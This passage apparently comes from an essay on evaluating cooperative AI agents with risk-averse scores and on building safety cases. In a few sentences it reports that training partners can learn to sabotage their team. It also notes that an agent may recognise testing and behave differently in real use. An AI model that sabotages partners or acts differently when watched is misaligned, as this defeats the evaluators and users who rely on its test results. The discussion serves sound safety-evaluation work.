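The less cautious agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 points per episode as a team, while the most cautious ones hunted hare and earned about 20. A stag is worth only twice as much as a hare, so the most cautious teams seem to have completed fewer hunts as well. Agents trained without risk aversion, including those trained for a Nash equilibrium, also learned to hunt stag, but earned between these two amounts.

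Gonzales and colleagues then randomly replaced some of the partner's actions with one fixed action, such as moving in a particular direction. The cautious agents kept most of their reward at every level of disturbance, while the stag hunters' reward dropped sharply. But the share of reward kept compares each agent only with its own undisturbed result, so it can mislead in the same way as the "robustness ratio" of CVaR to the mean. A team that keeps 40% of 60 points still has 24, more than a cautious team earns with no disturbance.

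Risk aversion reduced reward much less in Overcooked. All the risk-averse agents earned about as much with their training partners as risk-neutral agents did, and at least as much as agents trained for a Nash equilibrium. When the partner's action was replaced 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their reward, while less risk-averse agents, risk-neutral agents and Nash agents kept less than 40%.

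The paper also paired agents that had not trained together. Moderately cautious agents earned two to three times as much reward as their Nash-trained partners. Since both players get the same reward for each delivery, this gap presumably comes from the extra points for steps such as filling the pot. It suggests that the cautious agents did more of the work, but it isn't evidence that their teams delivered more soup.

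These results come from a single training run per setting. Averaging over 200 test episodes reduces the noise in the test, but another training run might have produced different behavior. This matters especially in the stag hunt, where chance events early in training can determine whether a pair settles on stag or hare.

### Does caution discourage cooperation?

A common objection to pessimistic scores is that they reward agents for refusing to cooperate, and the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma both support it. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection to how such agents are trained, which is that partners trained to minimize the team's score learn to sabotage the team. ROTATE also addresses this problem.

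To solve this, they first train a model to imitate many cooperative ways of playing, then freeze it so that it can't learn sabotage. A second program searches the partners this model can produce for those with which the agent has the most regret. They estimate regret as the score two copies of a partner achieve together minus the score the partner achieves with the agent. They argue that restricting the partners to cooperative ones would not be enough, because a search for the lowest score would still select the weakest partners.

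The resulting agent did better than those from five earlier methods in live games of Overcooked with people. But by design, it trains only with well-meaning partners, so its training doesn't prepare it for sabotage.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, reply to the general objection with games in which caution increases cooperation. They use the same kind of equilibrium as Gonzales and colleagues. In one of their examples, two players each get 1 point if at least one of them does a shared task, and a player who works loses 0.4 points. A player who works therefore always gets 0.6, while one who doesn't gets 1 if the partner works and 0 otherwise.

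Suppose again that 90% of partners cooperate, which now means that they do the work. The scores then select the following behavior in the two games:

| Score | Stag hunt | Shared task |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Hunt stag | Leave the work to the partner |
| CVaR, 20% tail | Hunt hare | Work |
| Minimum | Hunt hare | Work |
| Maximum regret | Hunt stag 25% of the time | Work 60% of the time |

Choosing agents by their average score favors cooperation in the stag hunt and selfishness in the shared task, while choosing by CVaR or the minimum does the reverse. If the partner fails to cooperate, the agent's effort is wasted in the stag hunt but most needed in the shared task, so a cautious agent contributes effort only in the shared task.

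Qu and colleagues prove a version of this for games with two players and a finite number of actions. They measure free-riding by the difference between the players' costs, and show that if the players are risk-averse enough, no equilibrium has a large difference. In another class of games, they prove that the shared reward rises steadily as the players become more risk-averse, as long as an equilibrium exists.

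A higher shared reward doesn't always leave the players better off, because their effort also adds to their losses. The paper illustrates this with two robots that push an object toward a target. Each robot's loss is half the square of the remaining distance plus half the square of its own force. If the target is 1 unit away, risk-neutral robots push with an average force of 1/3 each, and the object stops 1/3 of a unit short. Ignoring a constant term for randomness, each robot loses 0.111. With moderate risk aversion, each pushes with a force of 0.4 and loses only 0.100, the smallest loss possible when the robots share the work equally. With more risk aversion, each pushes with a force of 0.5 and the object reaches the target, but the extra effort raises the loss to 0.125.

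More caution can thus help up to a point and then hurt. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) deals with uncertain payoffs instead of uncertain partners, but there too equilibrium behavior can reverse direction as players become more risk-averse.

Qu and colleagues also tested the idea by training pairs of agents in a simplified kitchen. Each pair earned points together for moving onions to a pot, but each agent lost points for its own steps and collisions. Ordinary training always produced pairs in which one agent avoided moving and relied on the other. Two such idle agents from different pairs got little done together. For the risk-averse version, the researchers trained each agent with an adversary in place of its partner, and penalized the adversary for acting differently from the real partner. Both agents then did some of the work. These pairs scored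 higher than the ordinary ones, and their agents did about as well with new partners as with their own.

In a game where two chasers try to catch a runner, the risk-averse agents did slightly worse in training but better with new partners and a new runner. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that risk aversion just makes agents too conservative in some games. They compare risk aversion with only one standard training method, so their experiments don't show that it works better than training with a varied set of partners.

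The effect of a pessimistic score depends on whose results it counts as well as on the game. In the stag hunt, CVaR at the 20% level and the minimum both select hare when only the agent's points count. Suppose the evaluator adds the partner's points. With a stag-hunting partner, the total is 8 if the agent hunts stag and 3 if it hunts hare. With a hare-hunting partner, the totals are 3 and 6. CVaR is now 5.5 for stag and 3 for hare, so it selects stag. The minimum is 3 for both, but an agent can raise it to 4.875 by hunting stag three eighths of the time.

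Counting both players' points is reasonable for a team but less suitable for an agent that bargains on someone's behalf, because the other side's gains would offset the user's losses in the score.

The objection is therefore right about some games and wrong about others. An evaluator can often tell which games are which before training begins by comparing the best response to the worst partner with the best responses to common partners. Where these are similar, as they seem to be in the cooking games, training for the minimum should reduce cooperation only slightly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent has to choose its opening move before it can tell partners apart, and the best opening move against a defector prevents cooperation with a copy of itself, so a developer who wants the highest possible minimum has to give up that cooperation.

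## Which safety claims each score can support

Developers who release an agent usually have to persuade someone else, such as a customer or a regulator, that it is safe enough. To do this, they have to turn a score, such as an average of 7 or a CVaR of 4, into a claim that others can check, and different claims need different scores.

| Claim | Score | Premises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected harm per interaction is below h. | Average harm | The estimated mix matches the mix in use, and a single harm has a known maximum size | A random sample of interactions |
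| The agent scores below x with at most 1% of partners. | 1% lower quantile | The estimated mix matches the mix in use | About 300 independently drawn partners, all with scores of x or more |
| The agent averages at least x with every group that makes up at least 5% of the mix. | 5% CVaR | The estimated mix matches the mix in use | Repeated episodes with many partners, or a model that predicts scores from partners' attributes |
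| The agent averages at least x in every mix in the set Q. | Distributionally robust score | The future mix is in Q, and the agent's score with each type stays the same | A score for every type in Q, and data on how far mixes shift |
| The agent scores at least x with every partner in class C. | Minimum | Every partner the agent will meet is in C | A proof or an exhaustive check; an unsuccessful search for a bad partner is weaker |
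| The agent falls at most r short of the best attainable score with every partner in class C. | Maximum regret | Every partner the agent will meet is in C | Upper limits on the best attainable scores |

These are safety claims only if the score measures the harm in question. The partner scores in the running example measure the agent's own results, so they can't support a claim about its partners' safety.

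### What each claim requires

Expected harm is an average of harms, not of scores. Suppose a negotiating agent saves $10 for each of 99 customers and loses $500 for the hundredth. Its average gain is $4.90 per customer, but its expected harm is $5 per customer.

The evaluator also needs to know how large a single harm can be. After n harmless random interactions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, as in the test for quantiles. If no single harm can exceed B, the expected harm per interaction is then below about 3B/n. For example, if every purchase is capped at $1,000, 3,000 harmless purchases support the claim that the expected harm per purchase is below about $1. Without a cap, no number of harmless purchases could support that claim, because a harm too rare to occur in the test could be large enough to raise the expected harm above $1.

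Because the claim is about interactions, the mix has to weight each partner by how often it interacts. If saboteurs make up 1% of partners but each start ten times as many negotiations as any other partner, they account for 9% of negotiations, and Open's average falls from 8.29 to 7.61.

The quantile claim is true whenever the 1% quantile is at least x. If the quantile is lower, the claim is true only when the agent scores below x with exactly 1% of partners. For example, Guarded has a 1% quantile of 0, but it scores below 5 only with saboteurs, who make up exactly 1% of the mix, so the claim is true for x = 5. If saboteurs made up 1.1%, it would be false.

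Guarded's 5% CVaR is 4, so the CVaR claim is true of it for any x up to 4. Li and colleagues say developers can explain this guarantee to many kinds of stakeholders, and suggest that developers can often choose the group size in a principled way, for instance 20% of the data. Smaller groups may do much worse, as the saboteurs do with Guarded. If the evaluator predicts scores from attributes such as language, the claim also covers only groups that differ in those attributes.

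The robust claim requires the agent's score with each type to stay the same. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for calling a method robust after testing only a few changes. They list five things that can change: the starting situation, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions take effect, how the environment responds, and how it earns rewards. When they tested three learning algorithms in a simple grid world, the ranking depended on which of these changed. None of the earlier studies they examined had tested a change in what the agent observes or in how its actions take effect.

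A set of partner mixes covers only changes in who the partners are. An agent could score worse with the same partners if its operator moved it to a platform that cuts off long messages or added a filter that blocks some of its replies.

Proving a minimum score is sometimes easy. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects scores at least 3 points with every possible partner. For any other agent in that game, an evaluator who knows its action probabilities can work backward from the last round to find the partner's most damaging move after each of the 21 histories. This gives the exact minimum over all partners without running any test games.

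Go is far too large for this method. A reliable minimum often comes from a limit outside the agent. If the payment system rejects any purchase above $1,000, no partner can take more than that in one purchase, however cleverly it negotiates. Class C then consists of all partners that can't tamper with the payment system.

Regret alone can support a claim that an agent is competent, but not that it avoids harm. An agent with a regret of at most r scores at least b − r with a partner whose best attainable score is b, so a claim about harm would also require the developer to show that b is high enough. Guarded has a maximum regret of 2, which guarantees a score of at least 7 with cooperative partners but only 0 with saboteurs.

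### Partners who choose the agent

A claim can be well supported at release and still fail in use. The following table applies four common conditions to each score.

| Score | Partners seek out a weak agent | Nobody can undo the harm | Many copies share one fault | Large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | Fails unless the mix allows for it | Treats one ruinous loss like many small ones | Hides the chance of mass failure | Total harm grows with use |
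| 1% quantile | The agent may now score below x with more than 1% | Doesn't limit harm to the worst 1% | Hides the chance of mass failure | 1% of ten million partners is 100,000 |
| 5% CVaR | Still limits the average if no type's share grows more than twentyfold | Limits only group averages | Hides the chance of mass failure | A group of 4% of ten million is 400,000 |
| Robust score | Holds if the set includes the new mix | Limits only averages | Hides the chance of mass failure | Total harm grows with use |
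| Minimum | Holds if the new partners are in C | Holds if it covers every single episode | Holds for every copy, unless the proof has an error | Holds at any scale |
| Maximum regret | Holds if the new partners are in C | Doesn't limit harm | Doesn't limit harm | Doesn't limit harm |

Evaluators estimate the partner mix before release, when partners can't yet choose the agent. Suppose that after release, exploitative partners learn that Open is easy to cheat and come to it ten times as often, while other partners come as often as before. The exploitative share of Open's mix rises from 4% to 29%, and Open's average falls from 8.29 to 6.36. Exploitative partners gain less from Guarded, so suppose its mix and its average of 7.00 stay the same. Open's average drops below Guarded's once exploitative partners come to Open more than about 6.4 times as often as before.

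Each agent's weaknesses help determine which partners it meets, so no single estimate of the mix of partners is right for both agents. An evaluator who compares the two on last year's mix will overrate the one that is easier to exploit.

Open's original 10% CVaR, 3.4, is still a lower limit on its new average, because no type's share has grown more than tenfold. But Open no longer averages at least 3.4 with every group that makes up 10% of the mix. Exploitative partners now make up 29%, and Open averages 1 with them. Its 10% CVaR in the new mix is 0.93. Its minimum and its maximum regret are unchanged.

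Developers can anticipate some of this by measuring how much each type of partner gains from the agent, since those who gain most have the most reason to come back. They can also release the agent to a few users first and compare the actual mix of partners with the estimated one. Neither method would reveal a trick that nobody has discovered yet.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Suppose an agent earns its user $10 in 9,999 of every 10,000 transactions and loses the user's entire savings of $50,000 in the remaining one. The user gains $5 per transaction on average. A bank that reimburses losses for thousands of users could accept this risk. But a user who makes 10,000 transactions has a 63% chance of losing everything, and may then have no money left to earn back the loss.

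The minimum partner score can also hide rare harm, because each partner score is an average over episodes. An agent that deletes a partner's records in one episode out of a thousand can have a high score with every partner. When harm is permanent, the developer needs a limit that applies to every episode, like the one in the payment system.

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if its risk is "instantaneous or irremediable", as well as plausible, measurable, severe and new.

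Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare catastrophes. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It equals 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that causes severe harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks. The paper also defines frequency and average severity as separate measures, which do distinguish these agents.

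### Copies that share a fault

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any given month. On average, 10 copies fail per month. If they fail independently, the worst 1% of months average about 19 failures. If all copies share a fault that a single event triggers in every copy, 99% of months have no failures and 1% have 1,000.

A score calculated over single interactions can be the same in both cases. To see the difference, the evaluator has to add up the failures of all copies in each month and calculate CVaR over the monthly totals. Estimating this CVaR requires evidence about what the copies have in common, which more tests of one copy can't provide.

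Copies of the same language model with the same instructions are unlikely to fail independently, because a partner who finds a trick that works on one can try it on all the others. Risks can also come from models acting together. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework neglects the risk that a collection of models, or one model embedded in a larger system, might cause a catastrophe.

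Safeguards can share faults too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection, including isolated test environments and monitoring, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm. If three layers each fail in 1% of cases and fail independently, all three fail together in one case in a million. If a single cause disables all three in 0.1% of cases, they fail together in at least one case in a thousand. A safety claim based on layers therefore needs evidence about shared causes of failure as well as a failure rate for each layer.

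### Exposure

A partner type with a share of one in 10,000 may seem negligible. If p is its share, the probability that the agent meets it at least once in N independent interactions is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each interaction independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 interactions is 63%. The tail level therefore has to depend on *exposure*, the total number of interactions the claim covers. A 1% tail that seems strict for a pilot with 50 users is much too lenient for a product with millions of users.

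Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance of even one bad encounter in 10,000 interactions. The share of bad partners must then be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/10,000), or about one in 195,000. To rule out a larger share with 95% confidence, the developer must test about 584,000 random partners without a failure. That is about 58 test partners for each interaction after release, and the ratio stays the same for products with more interactions.

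The test has to be so large because the worst partner may appear only after it ends. If the test partners and the later partners come from the same mix, each is equally likely to be the worst, so a test with as many partners as the agent will later meet has only a 50% chance of including the worst one.

Sampling alone can't support a claim that a widely used agent will never have a bad encounter. Developers can instead limit the damage each encounter can cause, restrict which partners the agent meets, or stop all copies of the agent after the first failure. Stopping helps only if people notice the first failure quickly and can tolerate it.

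The 63% figure assumes that partners arrive independently. Suppose instead that the 10,000 partners are 100 groups of 100 accounts, each group run by one company, and that each group has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The chance of meeting any harmful partner falls to about 1%, but if the agent meets one, it meets all 100 in that group. The expected number of harmful partners is one in both cases.

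Operators can also make exposure look smaller by dividing it up. If an operator spreads 10,000 interactions evenly over 100 accounts, each account has only a 1% chance of meeting a one-in-10,000 partner. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, studies a similar trick in a proposed insurance scheme that charges operators for each risky action based on their accumulated exposure. Operators could try to pay less by spreading their activity over new sessions or related companies. Chen proves that this doesn't work if the insurer calculates the charge from the total exposure of everything under common control. An evaluator who sets a tail level should add up exposure in the same way.

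Some industries state their targets per unit of exposure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Multiplying this rate by the number of hours a fleet will fly gives the expected number of catastrophic errors.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Companies in several dangerous industries present claims like these in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems could use safety cases to explain why they consider their systems safe enough. Its definition of developers excludes companies that build products on these systems, although those companies may know more about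 which partners an agent will meet.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a purchasing agent's expected loss is below $1 per purchase. The evidence is the 3,000 harmless purchases and the $1,000 payment limit from the earlier example. The argument is the calculation that leads from this evidence to the claim.

The argument also has premises, and each becomes a smaller claim with its own evidence:

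- The test purchases came from the mix of sellers that the agent will meet. The developer can compare them with records from similar services.
- The payment limit works. Engineers can try to get around it.
- The operator runs the version that the evaluator tested. An auditor can check this.
- Someone would have noticed a loss. The developer can plant known losses in the records and see whether reviewers find them.

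With this structure, a critic can see which part of the case to challenge and which claims would still hold if the challenge succeeded. If dishonest sellers start seeking out the agent, the first premise fails, and so does the claim about expected loss. The payment limit still supports the weaker claim that no single purchase can lose more than $1,000.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that existing safety cases for frontier AI often depart from the engineering tradition. In one published framework, evidence directly follows the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They also object to calling a system safe mainly because pre-release tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of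 its safety case.

The alternative safety case begins with a list of hazards and an acceptable level of risk, and the developer keeps it up to date until the system is retired. By this standard, a score from a single evaluation can support only one branch of the case, and only until the agent or its mix of partners changes.

Other researchers doubt that safety cases help at all. Feakins and colleagues report Greenblatt's argument that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, but concede that a badly made one can become a bureaucratic exercise that merely approves a decision.

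### Mixes and tail levels in published documents

A statement of acceptable risk for an agent with many partners would have to specify a partner mix and usually a tail level. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

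According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, so they don't cover the partners an agent meets after release. They do recommend that developers track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress. This matters for every score in the first table, because an agent that behaves differently in tests would score differently with its partners in actual use.

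In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists the main headings of the guidelines, including worst-case stress tests, monitoring, recorded dissents and a complete account of remaining risks. The list doesn't include a partner mix or a tail level, although the guidelines expand on many of the headings and could give figures there. A stress test can support a claim about the minimum score only if the testers state which class of partners or situations they searched. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

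By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. It describes a qualitative standard, in which reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the standard is met.

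InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal from OpenAI's leaders that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set limit on capabilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Perplexity is calculated from an average over a body of text, so it depends on the mix of texts just as an average partner score depends on the mix of partners. It also measures what a model can do, not whom it might harm. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from the company's internal code.

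### Picking the flattering score

Every developer can find a score that makes its agent look good because there are so many scores. Open's developer can truthfully advertise the highest average of the three agents, Guarded's can advertise the highest 10% CVaR and the lowest maximum regret, and Closed's can advertise the highest minimum.

One remedy is to specify the claim before the test, including the mix of partners, the tail level and the lowest acceptable score. This helps less if the developer chooses them, because a developer who has watched an agent during training already has a good idea of which level will favor it. A customer or regulator should therefore set the level, or derive it from expected exposure. Kasirzadeh criticizes safety frameworks for adopting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. Others can at least check the justification for a level derived from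 exposure by asking how many interactions the developer expects and what chance of a bad encounter is acceptable.

Another remedy is to publish CVaR at every tail level, as a curve that runs from the minimum on the left to the average on the right. Readers can then use the level they prefer, or find the certificate α* for the lowest average they would accept. They can also reconstruct all the lower quantiles, because the slope of α × CVaR at any level is the quantile at that level. For Open, α × CVaR rises from 0.04 at 5% to 0.34 at 10%, so the slope is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, which is Open's score with erratic partners.

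The curves also show when the choice of tail level doesn't matter. Without saboteurs, Guarded's curve would be at or above Closed's at every level. With saboteurs, Closed is ahead at small levels and Guarded at larger ones, so anyone who prefers one agent has to justify their choice of level.

A developer who chooses the mix of partners can still make an agent's curve look better, for example by leaving out saboteurs. The curve also doesn't show which partners are in the tail, and readers can't calculate regret from it. Its left end depends on very few partners and needs a confidence limit. Publishing the underlying table, with each partner type's share, score and best attainable score, solves most of these problems because readers can then calculate any of the scores using their own mix.

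The report should also identify the exact version of the agent. Chen designs penalties that remove operators' incentive to insure a reliable model and then run a less reliable one. Chen adds that preventing such manipulation doesn't make the agent safe, since it can still fail when an honest operator deploys it.

Evaluators also need a rule for invalid outputs. In Chen's tests, the software rejected about 36% of the actions that the model Kimi-K2.5 attempted, before they took effect, because their format was invalid. Counting these as harmless would make an unreliable model look safe. Under Chen's proposed contract, a person reviews invalid actions and the operator pays a fee. An evaluator could report the share of invalid outputs next to the harm rate.

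Finally, the report should specify when the claim expires. If cooperative partners are the only ones that can turn exploitative, Open averages at least 6 until exploitative partners make up about 33% of its mix. Open's operator could promise to retest it as soon as the exploitative share in the logs passes 15%, which would leave some time before the claim becomes false.
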